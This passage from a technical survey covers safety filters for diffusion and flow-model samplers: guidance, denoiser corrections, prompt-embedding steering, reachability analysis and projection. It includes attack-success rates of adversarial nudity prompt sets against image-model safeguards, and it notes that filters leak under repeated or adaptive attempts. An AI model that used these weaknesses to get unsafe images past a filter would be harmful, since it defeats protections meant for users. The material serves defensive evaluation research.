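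If the shields don't overlap, the corrected estimate is outside all of them. Many samplers output this estimate at their final step, so for them the guarantee also covers the finished sample. The guarantee doesn't hold when shields overlap, because the method adds the pushes together. If an estimate is halfway between two protected pictures less than 2r apart, the pushes cancel and it stays inside both shields. Kirchhof and colleagues accept this to avoid solving a quadratic program. They also found it useful to multiply the pushes by 1.6, which can move an estimate out of one shield and into another.

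The guarantee covers only distance from the listed pictures, so it has all the weaknesses of distance as a measure of copying. If the method measures distance between latent samples, the many-to-one decoder is a problem because samples that are far apart may decode to similar pictures.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, start from an exact formula. The estimate x̂ averages over everything the sample could become, so it is a mixture of the average safe outcome and the average unsafe one:

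x̂ = P(safe) x̂_safe + P(unsafe) x̂_unsafe

The probabilities here depend on the current sample and sampling time. Solving for the safe average gives

x̂_safe = x̂ + β (x̂ − x̂_unsafe), where β = P(unsafe)/P(safe)

Suppose safe outcomes average 1, unsafe ones average −1 and the chance of an unsafe outcome is 20 per cent. Then x̂ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, and the formula gives 0.6 + 0.25 × 1.6 = 1, the safe average. A sampler that used x̂_safe throughout would produce the model's own distribution with the unsafe outputs removed. This is the ideal result for a filter.

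Nobody can compute β or x̂_unsafe exactly for a large image model. The practical method, Safe Denoiser, replaces x̂_unsafe with a weighted average of stored unsafe pictures, giving more weight to those more likely to have produced the current noisy sample. It replaces β with a rough measure of closeness to the stored pictures, times a constant that the designer tunes. It applies the correction only early in sampling, because applying it late damaged the pictures. These approximations do not preserve the exact formula's guarantee of safety.

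Results varied with the category. When the researchers tried to stop a model from generating chihuahuas, the share of pictures that a classifier recognised as chihuahuas fell from 68 per cent to zero. When they tried to remove women from the output of a face generator, the share of female faces fell only from 64 to 56 per cent. Stored examples probably represent one breed of dog much better than they represent half of all human faces.

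Unsafe examples can also catch content that a text filter misses. When the researchers prompted Stable Diffusion v1.4 for an image of Barbie as the face of the world's most famous paintings, it imitated *The Scream*, although the prompt named neither the painting nor Edvard Munch. After they gave the filter four versions of the painting as unsafe examples, the model still drew Barbie but no longer copied Munch's style.

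Kim and colleagues used Safety-Guided Flow in their study of time windows. This method pushes the sample away from a weighted average of nearby examples, and the push fades as the sample moves away from all of them. They show that Safe Denoiser's push has the same form up to a scaling factor, and that Shielded Diffusion's push can match the strength of Safety-Guided Flow's at a chosen distance.

### Steering through the prompt

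A text-to-image model converts the prompt into a text embedding, a list of numbers that influences the drift at every step. Na and colleagues adjust this embedding instead of the sample. At a sampling step, they estimate the finished picture, compute a safety score g for it, and change the embedding c in the direction that raises the score:

c ← c + ρ ∇_c g(x̂)

The constant ρ sets the strength. The network then computes its drift with the new embedding, as if the user had entered a slightly different prompt. This may help keep the sample among images that the model can draw, whereas pushing the sample directly can move it to any point that scores well.

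They compared the two approaches on ordinary prompts, using the same classifier. The FID (lower is better) was 23.2 for the original model, 22.0 when they adjusted the embedding and 26.9 when they pushed the sample directly. In a separate test on artistic styles, the language model GPT-4o recognised Van Gogh's style in all of the original model's pictures for the relevant prompts, and in 30 per cent after they adjusted the embedding.

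This is also soft guidance, because a step in a safer direction may be too small to reach safety. The classifier's mistakes matter here too, since the embedding moves in whatever direction raises the classifier's score.

### What the attack tests measured

Researchers often test these methods with the three sets of nudity prompts from the study of time windows: Ring-A-Bell (79 prompts in these tests), UnlearnDiff (116), and MMA-Diffusion (1,000). The MMA-Diffusion prompts contain no explicit reference to nudity, so safeguards that look for unsafe words or concepts in the text often miss them.

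The table shows how often attacks on Stable Diffusion v1.4 succeeded, meaning that NudeNet, an automatic nudity detector, gave the picture a nudity probability above 0.6. The safeguard SAFREE modifies the text embedding to remove unsafe concepts. In each of the last three rows, it is combined with another method. The method added in the final row, from *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026), checks at each step whether suppressing the unsafe content would also damage the rest of the picture, then applies a strong correction, a milder one or none.

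| Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% |
| SAFREE and Safe Denoiser | 12.7% | 20.7% | 46.9% |
| SAFREE and Safety-Guided Flow | 5.1% | 16.4% | 42.3% |
| SAFREE and Decoupled Safety Control | 2.5% | 13.7% | 16.7% |

Safety-Guided Flow reduced the attack success rate on every collection of prompts, with little effect on ordinary prompts. Its FID on ordinary prompts was 23.7, compared with 25.3 for SAFREE alone (lower is better), although the images matched their prompts slightly less well. But more than four in ten MMA-Diffusion prompts still produced forbidden content, and the method does not guarantee that any single image is safe.

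Some differences in the table could be due to chance. On Ring-A-Bell, 5.1 per cent is 4 pictures out of 79, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 2 and 12 per cent. The newest method had 2 failures there instead of 4, and 16 instead of 19 on UnlearnDiff, but neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. On the 1,000 MMA-Diffusion prompts, it had 167 failures instead of 423, which is too large a difference to be due to chance.

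The choice of detector matters more. Kim and colleagues selected their 515 unsafe examples from pictures that NudeNet rated above 0.6, then used NudeNet to score the results. Nude pictures that NudeNet fails to recognise would be missing from the examples and would also count as safe in the results. Na and colleagues relied on NudeNet even more in their nudity tests, using it both to guide the sampler and as the main measure of success, though they also checked the results with a second classifier.

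Counting only the pictures above the threshold can also miss part of the problem. On Ring-A-Bell, adding Safety-Guided Flow to SAFREE lowered the share of flagged pictures by 82 per cent but the average nudity probability by only 57 per cent, from 0.311 to 0.133. Some pictures may have moved just below the threshold without becoming clearly safe.

The success rates also describe a single attempt. If attempts are independent, a user has a 65 per cent chance of at least one success in 20 attempts at the 5.1 per cent rate, and a 94 per cent chance in five attempts at the 42.3 per cent rate. The tests also used prompts fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker could keep changing a prompt in response to the filter.

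### Newer models

Results on newer models are mixed. On Stable Diffusion 3, the Ring-A-Bell prompts succeeded 30.4 per cent of the time without a safeguard. SAFREE lowered this only to 27.8 per cent and Safe Denoiser to 20.3 per cent. *Decoupled Safety Control* reports 3.8 per cent for its method combined with SAFREE. The low rate without a safeguard may mean that prompts optimised against older models work less well on Stable Diffusion 3.

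Na and colleagues tested violent content on three newer models, using 250 Ring-A-Bell prompts. This test is less circular than the nudity one, because CLIP supplied the score that guided the sampler and GPT-4o judged the pictures. At the settings they used, the share of safe pictures rose from 11 to 70 per cent on FLUX, from 12 to 68 per cent on Stable Diffusion 3 and from 4 to 77 per cent on SDXL.

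Kaippilly Mana and colleagues found that some older safeguards that worked on an older model did not help on a newer one. Their test used 1,000 prompts, most of them hateful or otherwise unsafe, and an automatic judge that shares no components with their method. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, SAFREE lowered the toxicity score from 0.28 to 0.21, and Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers away from a list of unsafe concepts, lowered it to 0.17. On SDXL, the newer model, the score was 0.31 without a safeguard, 0.30 with SAFREE and 0.32 with Safe Latent Diffusion.

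To catch harmful combinations, TIDIER stores known stereotypes and harmless alternatives in a graph. During sampling, it decodes a preview of the image and computes a margin m, the preview's greatest similarity to any harmful concept minus its greatest similarity to any safe one. If m exceeds a threshold γ, the sampler returns to an earlier step and continues with a repaired prompt. A designer could use γ − m as a barrier function, but TIDIER does not enforce it as a condition on every step. TIDIER lowered image toxicity by up to 64 per cent. The graph began with 49 concepts and 31 stereotype patterns, and people review proposed additions, so new combinations may get through until someone adds them.

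Models that generate images in only a few steps are also vulnerable. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) tested methods that erase a concept by changing a model's weights rather than filtering its samples. On FLUX Schnell, Ring-A-Bell attacks succeeded 84.7 per cent of the time without a defence and 31.9 per cent with the best of five methods. For UnlearnDiff attacks, the figures were 87.9 and 45.5 per cent. A filter for such a model would also have only a few steps in which to act, and their large size would make linearisation errors worse. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) uses a nudity classifier to edit the velocity of a flow model, much like adding a correction u to the drift. But it sets the edit's strength partly by how well the images still match their prompts, not by how much correction a safety condition requires.

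Stronger suppression can also damage ordinary pictures. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) compares its own method, which optimises pictures during sampling, with AdvUnlearn, a retrained model. AdvUnlearn produced less detectable nudity on four sets of adversarial prompts, but its FID on ordinary prompts was worse, at 44.6 compared with 12.9 for the sampling method.

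Some newer tests use more than one kind of detector. *Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) evaluates a version of FLUX that the researchers tuned to produce unsafe content. It checks the images with both NudeNet and a vision-language model, which can also recognise violent or disturbing scenes that contain no nudity.

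## Is reachability analysis possible when a sample has thousands of dimensions?

A barrier filter chooses each correction from the current value of h and its gradient, without working out where the sample could end up later. Reachability analysis determines, for every position the sample might be in, whether the best available corrections can still make the output safe. The standard method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, does this by solving a differential equation. Engineers can solve that equation numerically for a car, but not for a picture with thousands of dimensions. How much this matters depends on how large the filter's corrections are allowed to be.

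### The value function

Let r be the sampling time left, 1 − s. The value function V(x, r) is the worst safety margin that a sample at x will meet if the filter makes the best possible corrections from now on:

V(x, r) = max over corrections of (min of h over the time left)

If V is zero or more, the filter can keep the sample safe. If V is negative, no permitted correction can prevent a violation, and x belongs to the backward reachable set.

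To find V, consider a short time dt. The worst margin from now on is either the present margin or the worst margin after dt, whichever is smaller:

V(x, r) = min{h(x), max over u of V(x + (v + u)dt, r − dt)}

For very small dt, this becomes the Hamilton–Jacobi equation:

min{h − V, max over u of ∇V · (v + u) − ∂V/∂r} = 0

with V = h when r = 0. Where V equals h, the present moment is the worst one. Where V is below h, the second term is zero, so V stays constant along the best path. For a machine that faces wind or other disturbances, Ganai and colleagues also take the minimum over every possible disturbance, which turns the calculation into a game against the worst case.

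The value function also yields a filter. The simplest version leaves the system alone while V is positive and switches to the u that maximises ∇V · u when V reaches zero. A smoother version uses V instead of h in the quadratic program:

∇V · (v + u) − ∂V/∂r ≥ −αV

The Hamilton–Jacobi equation implies that some permitted u makes the left-hand side at least zero. The program therefore has a solution wherever V ≥ 0, even if the designer has capped u, whereas with a hand-picked h it may have none.

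### A safe-looking sample that is already lost

Suppose a sample is safe when x ≥ 0, so h = x. The drift is −2, and the correction can't exceed 1 in size. The best correction is always +1, so x falls at a rate of 1. With time r left, a sample at x ends at x − r, which is also its lowest point. So V = x − r, and the filter can keep the sample safe only if x ≥ r. At x = 0.3 with half the sampling left (r = 0.5), h is positive, but the best possible output is −0.2.

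This V satisfies the equation. Its gradient is 1, the largest possible value of −2 + u is −1, and ∂V/∂r is also −1, so the second term is zero. The first term, h − V, equals r, which is never negative.

Two filters with α = 5 give different results on a sample that starts at x = 1.2, where V = 0.2. The filter based on h does nothing until s = 0.4, when x has fallen to 0.4. By then V is −0.2 and the sample can no longer be kept safe. It ends at −0.26, even with the largest permitted correction toward the end. The filter based on V starts to correct almost immediately, and the sample ends at 0.001.

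With α = 1, the filter based on h would also have acted early enough, and the sample would have ended at 0.18. But the designer can't tell from h alone which gain is low enough, and a gain that is too low causes unnecessary corrections.

V requires safety at every moment, so it would be negative at the start of nearly every sampling run. The appropriate value function for a sampler is the best achievable value of h at s = 1:

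V_end(x, r) = max over corrections of h(output)

In the example, V and V_end are equal because the sample is lowest at the end. They differ for a sample at −0.4 with no drift, the same cap and half the sampling left. In that case V is −0.4, but V_end is 0.1 because the filter can bring the sample into the safe set before sampling ends.

### Unlimited corrections

If the filter can push without limit in every coordinate, it can always hold a safe sample in place with the correction u = −v. V therefore equals h, and no sample that is safe now is bound to become unsafe. A large enough push can also move an unsafe sample into the safe set in whatever time remains. These results hold in any number of dimensions, including 196,608, and don't require solving the Hamilton–Jacobi equation.

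The function h is then sufficient for the filter if ∇h is nonzero on the boundary of the safe set. Gadginmath and colleagues make this assumption and conclude that their program with one condition always has a solution. But the assumption doesn't guarantee this, because ∇h can still be zero away from the boundary, such as at the centre of a round obstacle.

Reachability becomes informative when the designer limits the correction, for instance to keep samples close to what the model learned. One simple bound works in any number of dimensions. Suppose that h is the signed distance, the drift's speed never exceeds m, and the correction's length can't exceed c, which is smaller than m. By pushing directly against the drift, the filter can reduce the sample's speed to at most m − c. The sample then moves at most (m − c)r in the time left, and its signed distance can't fall by more than that. So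 the filter can save any sample with

h(x) ≥ (m − c)r

In the one-dimensional example, m = 2 and c = 1, and the bound gives the exact answer.

For a picture, the bound is almost useless. At s = 0, the drift of a perfectly trained flow model with straight training lines is the average training picture minus the noise. Gaussian noise in 196,608 dimensions has a length of about 443, so the drift's speed is at least roughly 443. With a cap of 100, the bound covers only samples that start at least about 343 inside the safe set, but a typical sample starts outside it. The bound is weak because it assumes the drift always pushes the sample toward the unsafe set, although the drift usually carries noise toward reasonable pictures. The exact value function would account for this, but computing it requires solving the equation.

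### The cost of a grid

The traditional method stores V at the points of a grid and works backward from r = 0. The number of points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The table assumes 100 points along each axis.

| System | Dimensions | Grid cells |
|---|---|---|
| Car with a position and a heading | 3 | 10^6 |
| Largest systems for which engineers have used grids in practice | 6 | 10^12 |
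| Path of 100 waypoints on a floor | 200 | 10^400 |
| Stable Diffusion latent sample | 16,384 | 10^32,768 |
| Colour image of 256 by 256 pixels | 196,608 | 10^393,216 |

The limit of six dimensions comes from Ganai and colleagues. At four bytes per cell, a grid of 10^12 cells takes up 4 terabytes. A coarser grid doesn't help much with images, since even a grid with two points per axis would have about 10^4,932 cells for the Stable Diffusion latent sample.

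Some methods handle more dimensions by exploiting a system's structure, for example by splitting it into parts that barely affect each other. A picture is hard to split this way because the network mixes all the pixels over many steps, so each pixel's future depends on the others. The quadratic program for a window does separate into one small problem per pixel, but only because it concerns a single step.

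Faster hardware has made small grids practical inside a robot's control loop. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) describes a GPU solver for problems with two to four dimensions. On a workstation GPU, it solves a four-dimensional pursuit problem in 16 milliseconds with 31 points per axis and in 220 milliseconds with 51. In single precision, the solver is about 6 to 17 times as fast as a widely used library on the same hardware.

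Weekly and Bayen acknowledge that computation time still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the time per cell stayed the same, a grid with 51 points per axis would take about 10 minutes to compute in six dimensions and about 120 years in ten. For systems with more than four dimensions, they recommend splitting the system or learning the value function.

A grid solution is an approximation too. In the four-dimensional test, the solver's default settings gave an unsafe set 7.1 to 7.5 per cent smaller than the library's. Most of the difference came from how each program treats the edges of the grid and smooths the solution, and matching these choices reduced it to at most 0.6 per cent. A designer who needs a guarantee should therefore add a margin even to a grid solution.

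### Learning the value function

DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns an estimate of V. Training adjusts the network until the Hamilton–Jacobi equation nearly holds at randomly drawn states. The network doesn't store a value for every grid cell, so memory no longer grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

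In principle, a developer could train such a network for a sampler. If the correction's length can't exceed c, the best correction points along ∇V, and the maximum in the equation is simply

∇V · v + c‖∇V‖

Each training state then needs one run of the generative model to find v. At 0.05 seconds per run, a million states would take about 14 hours. Knowing whether to trust the result is harder, because a million points cover almost none of a space with 196,608 dimensions.

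A large input isn't necessarily an obstacle. Ganai and colleagues list a learned method whose networks receive four colour images of 90 by 160 pixels. That is 172,800 numbers, nearly as many as in the picture above. But those images show a robot's surroundings, so relatively few quantities, such as the robot's position and the layout of the room, determine most of the numbers, whereas no such small set of quantities determines the noise at the start of sampling.

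### How wrong can a learned value be?

A false-safe state is one that the network classifies as safe although failure is already unavoidable. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) proves that the usual training objective favours this error. The true value function often has kinks, for example where passing an obstacle on the left is exactly as good as passing it on the right. The Hamilton-Jacobi equation doesn't apply in its ordinary form at a kink, so a function with kinks in the wrong places can satisfy it almost everywhere and still be wrong. The paper shows that in problems without disturbances, any such function is at or above the true value, so its errors make states look safer than they are.

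The error can be bounded in two ways. One is statistical, as in the method of Lin and Bansal (2023), which Jang and Xiao use in their evaluation. This method raises the threshold for calling a state safe until few or no simulations from randomly chosen states above it fail. If 3,000 independent states above the threshold produce no failures, the failure rate among states drawn the same way is probably below 0.1 per cent.

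The other kind is a formal bound that holds everywhere. Suppose that the learned function W never exceeds h, and that

max over u of ∇W · (v + u) − ∂W/∂r ≥ −ε

at every state and time. Along the path that the best corrections produce, W can then fall by at most εr, so any state with W ≥ εr is truly safe. With ε = 0.1 and all of the sampling left, a margin of 0.1 is enough. To use this result, the designer has to prove the inequality at every state, not just at the training points, and this becomes very difficult in high dimensions.

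Jang and Xiao train their network toward the case ε = 0. A function that never exceeds h and satisfies this inequality wherever it is nonnegative is a subsolution. It can miss safe states but never classifies an unsafe state as safe. The network's final layer subtracts a nonnegative amount from a smoothed version of h, which nearly ensures that the output never exceeds h. Jang and Xiao penalise violations of the inequality during training and otherwise make the claimed safe set as large as possible. They also search for the states with the worst violations and train on them again.

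A November 2026 study tested the method on a simulated car with three state variables. In nine arrangements of obstacles, the network never classified an unsafe state as safe, within the precision of the grid solution used for checking, and there were no collisions. It recognised between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent of the safe states. All six rival methods had some collisions, and their highest collision rates ranged from 0.6 to 14.6 per cent, depending on the method. The new method did fail in some crowded scenes, where more than six obstacles were close enough to matter and the software had to merge them.

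The next experiment used a quadrotor with ten state variables, for which no grid solution exists. The table gives the percentage of simulated flights that hit something after starting from a state the network classified as safe. DeepReach used a separately trained network for each scene.

| Scene | DeepReach | Jang and Xiao | Safe states recognised by Jang and Xiao's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few obstacles | 0.10% | 0.004% | 99.5% |
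| Many obstacles | 0.29% | 0.16% | 79.3% |
| Large room | 13.2% | 0.025% | 96.4% |

The reference for the last column is a set of states that trial flights had shown to be safe, because the complete safe set is unknown. Jang and Xiao don't claim a formal guarantee, since training encourages the inequality to hold but doesn't ensure it. Their method also relies on the fact that obstacles beyond a certain distance are irrelevant, so the network can take a small window around the robot as input. There is no equivalent window around a pixel when the generative model lets every part of the picture affect every other part.

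### Reachability with diffusion planners

Diffusion planners can avoid the problem of dimension by applying reachability to the robot instead of the sample. *DualShield* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) plans a car's movements this way. Each sample has 100 dimensions, with two controls at each of 50 steps. But the value function depends on only five quantities, which describe the relative motion of two cars: two for relative position, one for relative heading and one for each car's speed. Computing this function in advance on a grid of 100 × 100 × 64 × 8 × 8 points, about 41 million in total, took roughly three hours.

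DualShield uses this value function twice. During denoising, it simulates 2,000 candidate control sequences at each step and adds a penalty wherever a car would enter a state with V < 0. This is soft guidance, so the finished plan can still be unsafe. Before the car moves, a quadratic program therefore adjusts the first control to satisfy the barrier condition on V, allowing for the other driver's worst possible response. This hard filter acts in planning time and does not change the denoising steps.

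DualShield completed all 100 simulated U-turns in front of two oncoming cars without a collision, even though some of the cars accelerated to block the way. A similar diffusion planner that only penalised short distances to other cars collided in 10 per cent of trials. A planner that used the same value function without diffusion had no collisions but completed only 80 per cent of the turns. The comparison doesn't include a version with only the guidance or only the final filter, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

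The guarantee can also fail when several cars are nearby. DualShield computes V for each pair of cars and imposes one condition per pair. Jang and Xiao prove, for obstacles, that the lowest of the separate values can be too optimistic, because a robot may be able to avoid each obstacle alone but not all of them together. By the same reasoning, when a car can avoid each of its neighbours alone but not all of them together, the conditions in the program conflict, and DualShield relaxes them with a heavily penalised slack variable.

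Planning is also too slow for a moving car, which can't pause between controls as a simulation can. A planning step took 0.78 seconds on average, but each control lasts only 0.1 seconds. The researchers expect that running more of the work in parallel on graphics processors would reduce the time.

Two papers from autumn 2026 use reachability to train diffusion policies, which generate a robot's next action from noise. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) trains a network to estimate the worst future violation after each action. In states that the network predicts are safe, training favors high-reward actions among those also predicted to be safe. In other states, training favors actions that reduce the worst violation. Diffusion is useful because the safe actions may form separate groups, such as steering left or right of an obstacle, and a simple Gaussian policy could output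 the unsafe action in between.

On two speed-limit tasks, Safe Score Matching had the fewest violations of the five methods tested, averaging 0.5 violating steps per episode for a swimming robot and nearly zero for a running one. Its safety depends on the accuracy of the learned value. Li and colleagues prove that a margin of ε protects against errors of up to ε in that value, but they can't establish a bound on the error, so they assess safety by experiment, without a margin.

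Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026), in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, use a softer measure:

V_reach = average of γ^τ

where τ is the number of steps until the first violation and γ is slightly below 1. If no violation occurs, the term is zero. Training subtracts a multiple of this value from the reward, so the policy learns to avoid states that lead to trouble. The measure mixes likelihood with timing. With γ = 0.9, a certain violation in 20 steps counts the same as a 12 per cent chance of one now. Simsir and colleagues describe the value as a learning signal, not a safety certificate, and their training allows an average violation cost of 25 per episode. The method reduced violations substantially on several of ten tasks, but rival methods gave better results on two.

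Reachability analysis can also work on a learned summary of what a robot sees. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a world model, a network that predicts the results of a robot's actions, to compress camera images into a latent state. A classifier marks latent states that show a failure, such as sweets spilling from a bag. The method then estimates which earlier states make that failure unavoidable. In one experiment the latent state has 544 dimensions, far too many for an exact solution, so the method learns the value function by reinforcement learning.

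The filter reduced safety failures by 63.6 per cent compared with a policy trained only to imitate demonstrations. Nakamura and colleagues point out that even with a perfect solution, any assurance would apply only to the world model's predictions. If the training data contain no example of a bag tearing, for instance, the filter may not anticipate a tear.

### Value functions over sampling time

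DualShield, the two training methods and the latent filter all compute values for a robot as it moves. None of them computes a Hamilton–Jacobi safety value over sampling time, where the state would be a partly generated sample.

The closest relative is P(safe | x, s), the chance of a safe output without a filter, which some guidance methods already estimate. If L is its logarithm, then

∂L/∂s + v · ∇L + ½g²(ΔL + ‖∇L‖²) = 0

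where ΔL is the sum of the second derivatives of L. This is also a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, for a problem in which corrections have a price instead of a cap. Ganai and colleagues mention a broader link of the same kind between diffusion models and optimal control.

But this probability doesn't determine which samples a capped filter could save. In a flow without noise, each starting point leads to one output, so P(safe) is either 0 or 1. It is 0 for a sample that will narrowly miss the safe set, even if a tiny correction would bring it inside.

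Kim and colleagues describe their critical-window theorem as a reach–avoid analysis of denoising, but it doesn't compute which samples can reach the safe set by the deadline.

### What a barrier filter costs to run

A barrier filter avoids the exponential growth in computation because it evaluates h and its gradient only at the sample's current position. Its running time depends mainly on the form of the quadratic program. The work for a general program grows with the cube of the number of unknowns, so solving for 100 waypoints together takes about 10,000 times as much work as solving 100 separate programs, one for each waypoint.

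The closed form for a single condition needs little more than two dot products. For an image of 196,608 numbers, that is less than a million arithmetic operations, which is negligible compared with one run of a large network.

A learned barrier function takes more computation because it requires running the classifier and then a backward pass to get the gradient. A backward pass typically takes one to two times as long as a forward pass, so extending it through the generative model can double or triple the time a sampling step takes.

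In the *SafeDiffuser* experiments, a sampling step took between 0.007 and 0.106 seconds, or 0.7 to 10.6 seconds over 100 steps. The upper end of that range would be too slow for a robot that has to replan while moving.

Gadginmath and colleagues ran their constricting-tube experiments on a desktop computer with a Quadro RTX 4000 graphics card. A plan for pushing the T-shaped block took 47 to 63 milliseconds, and filtering added about 13 per cent to the time for generating images. Their paper also gives a figure of 33 milliseconds, but is inconsistent about whether this is per step or per sample. For a picture made in 200 steps, the total would be 6.6 seconds if the figure is per step and 0.033 seconds if it is per sample. The experiments used general-purpose optimisation software, so the closed form might be faster where it applies.

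Soft guidance can take even less computation. Safety-Guided Flow computes its push directly from distances to the reference images, without a quadratic program or a backward pass. With 515 reference images, it raised the time per picture from 3.18 to 3.22 seconds on Stable Diffusion v1.4, and from 4.22 to 4.32 seconds when the model also used SAFREE. With 3,200 reference images, the time with SAFREE rose to 4.70 seconds, mainly because Safety-Guided Flow sorts the distances between images to decide how far its push should extend.

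## How do these filters compare with other ways of constraining a sampler?

Researchers have constrained samplers in many other ways, some of them closely related to the barrier filter. Most of these methods leave the trained model unchanged and modify its sampling steps. They differ in whether they constrain intermediate samples or only the final output, and in whether they aim to change each sample only slightly or to sample from the model's distribution restricted to safe outputs.

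### Soft guidance

Soft guidance pushes the sample toward outputs that score well. If a classifier c(x, s) estimates the probability that a noisy sample will end up safe, the push is

u = w g² ∇log c(x, s)

where w sets the strength. A designer who can only score finished outputs can use u = w∇r(x̂) instead, where r is the score, or reward, and x̂ is the network's estimate of the finished output.

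In the ideal case, reward guidance produces outputs with probability proportional to p(x)e^(w r(x)). Suppose r is 0 for safe outputs and −1 for unsafe ones, and the model produces unsafe outputs 20 per cent of the time. With w = 5, 0.17 per cent of outputs are still unsafe, and no finite w brings this to zero. This reward also has no useful gradient because it jumps between two values, so designers use smooth rewards. With a large w, guidance then moves samples toward the highest reward, which can be far past the point where they became safe.

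Another soft method is to train the model with the constraint as an input. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, this lowered the total violation from 7.3 to 1.1 in one maze and from 12.4 to 1.7 in another.

### Projection

The simplest form of projection moves only the finished output to the nearest safe point. Christopher, Baek and Fioretto, in *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models* (2024), project after every sampling step:

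xₖ₊₁ = Π(y)

where y is the point that the uncorrected step would reach, including any noise, and Π(y) is the safe point nearest to it. The last step ends with a projection, so the output is safe whenever the software can compute Π. Christopher and colleagues have a convergence guarantee for convex safe sets and rely on experiments for other sets. In a set with holes or separate parts, the software may settle on a safe point that isn't the nearest one, or find none at all.

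If the constraint is linear, a barrier filter with the right gain does exactly the same thing. Let h(x) = a·x − b, and let v describe the whole movement of the step, so that y = x + vΔs. With α = 1/Δs, the largest gain that the finite-step safety theorem allows, the barrier condition is

a·(v + u) ≥ −h(x)/Δs

Multiplying by Δs and adding h(x) to both sides gives

h(y + uΔs) ≥ 0

The filter uses the shortest u that satisfies this condition, so uΔs is the shortest move from y into the safe set. Both methods move y by max(0, −h(y)) a/‖a‖².

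For instance, let the safe set be x ≥ 0, with x = 0.3, v = −8 and Δs = 0.1. The uncorrected step lands at −0.5, and both methods move it to 0. With a lower gain of α = 5, the filter requires the next value to be at least half of 0.3, so it moves the sample to 0.15. This is still a projection, but onto x ≥ 0.15. A constricting tube, while it is loose, instead moves the boundary below 0. When h is curved, the filter projects onto a flat approximation of the set.

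The two approaches therefore differ mainly in how strict they are at each moment. They can take the same time to run. On the simulated robot Hopper, Zhang and colleagues measured 0.93 seconds per sampling step for both projection and *SafeDiffuser*. In another task, where they could write the projection as a formula, a step took 0.026 seconds.

### What projection does to noisy samples

Gadginmath and colleagues compared their constricting tube with step-by-step projection on one bedroom picture whose lower third had to be nearly black. The tube produced dark furniture, while projection produced a dark band unrelated to the rest of the room, which they call a "black-tape effect". They attribute the band to projection ignoring the noise schedule.

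Judging by the reported numbers, a more specific cause may be that projection removes most of the noise early in sampling. In the bottom row, the constraint keeps each colour channel within about 0.32 of its target, but the noise in each channel normally has a standard deviation near 1 at that stage. The network therefore receives a smooth patch at a noise level where all its training patches were noisy. The tube still allows a noisy patch at that stage.

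*Constraint-Aware Flow Matching* (2026), whose authors include two of the three researchers behind projected diffusion, accepts the general criticism of projection. It argues that projection pushes samples into low-probability regions because the model wasn't trained with it, and proposes training the model to account for constrained sampling. This loses the advantage of using a pretrained model unchanged.

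Projection is harder in a latent space. In *Training-Free Constrained Generation With Stable Diffusion Models* (2025), Zampini, Christopher and colleagues decode the latent sample and measure how far the picture is from satisfying the constraint. They then use the gradient through the decoder to correct the latent sample while keeping it close to its original value. They point out that this isn't generally a projection. The nearest safe latent sample may not decode to the nearest safe picture. Suppose the decoder is D(z) = z² and a picture is safe if its value is at most 0.25 or at least 4. At z = 1.3 the picture is 1.69, and the nearest safe picture is 0.25, which comes from z = 0.5. But the nearest safe latent sample is z = 2, which decodes to 4.

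In simulations of physical systems, constraints are often equalities, such as conservation of mass. In *Physics-Constrained Flow Matching*, Utkarsh, Cai and colleagues (2025) correct the intermediate states during sampling so that the final solution satisfies the constraint exactly. They report that their method outperforms other constrained and unconstrained samplers on several differential equations, including some whose solutions contain shocks.

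### Models built for a bounded domain

A developer who knows the safe set before training can build it into the model. *Diffusion Models for Constrained Domains* (Fishman, Klarner and colleagues, 2023) does this with two noising processes. The reflected process bounces a sample back when a step would take it across the boundary. With a boundary at 0, a step that would land at −0.2 lands at 0.2 instead. The log-barrier process measures distance in a way that puts the boundary infinitely far away, so its steps shrink as the sample approaches the boundary.

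The starting noise in such a model is already inside the domain, so invariance is enough and the sample doesn't have to reach the domain by a set time. The constraint is part of both training and sampling, although Gadginmath and colleagues list this work among methods that project finished samples.

Mirror diffusion uses a change of variables. To keep a joint angle x between 0 and 1, the developer trains an ordinary model on y = log(x/(1 − x)), which can be any real number, and converts each output back with x = 1/(1 + e^(−y)). The result lies strictly between 0 and 1 whatever value of y the model generates. Training values of exactly 0 or 1 are a problem because they make y infinite.

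These models suit permanent limits, such as joint ranges. A new obstacle requires a new model, or at least more training. Mirror diffusion also can't handle a floor with a table in the middle, because no continuous, reversible change of variables turns a plane with a hole into a plane without one. Reflection can handle a hole in principle, but the software has to work out where each step hits the boundary.

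### Constraining only the output

Li, Alim and Azizan (2025) argue in *HardFlow* that constraining intermediate samples is unnecessarily restrictive and can rule out paths to better outputs. They add that the usual justification for step-by-step projection, which treats sampling as moving toward more probable data, depends on a particular kind of noisy sampler and doesn't apply to flow matching in general.

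Their alternative treats the whole run as one control problem:

minimise C(x(1)) + (λ/2) ∫ ‖u‖² ds subject to h(x(1)) ≥ 0

C is an optional cost, such as the length of a robot's path, and λ penalises large corrections. Solving this problem directly is very hard. In the maze task, a plan contains 2,304 numbers and sampling takes ten steps, which gives 48,384 unknowns linked by repeated runs of the network.

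HardFlow therefore solves a smaller problem at each step. For a flow with straight training lines, it works as follows, with s′ the sampling time after the step:

1. Take an ordinary step to y.
2. Run the network at y and estimate the finished output, x̂ = y + (1 − s′)v(y, s′).
3. Find a safe output z with a low cost C that is close to x̂.
4. Move the sample to y + s′(z − x̂).

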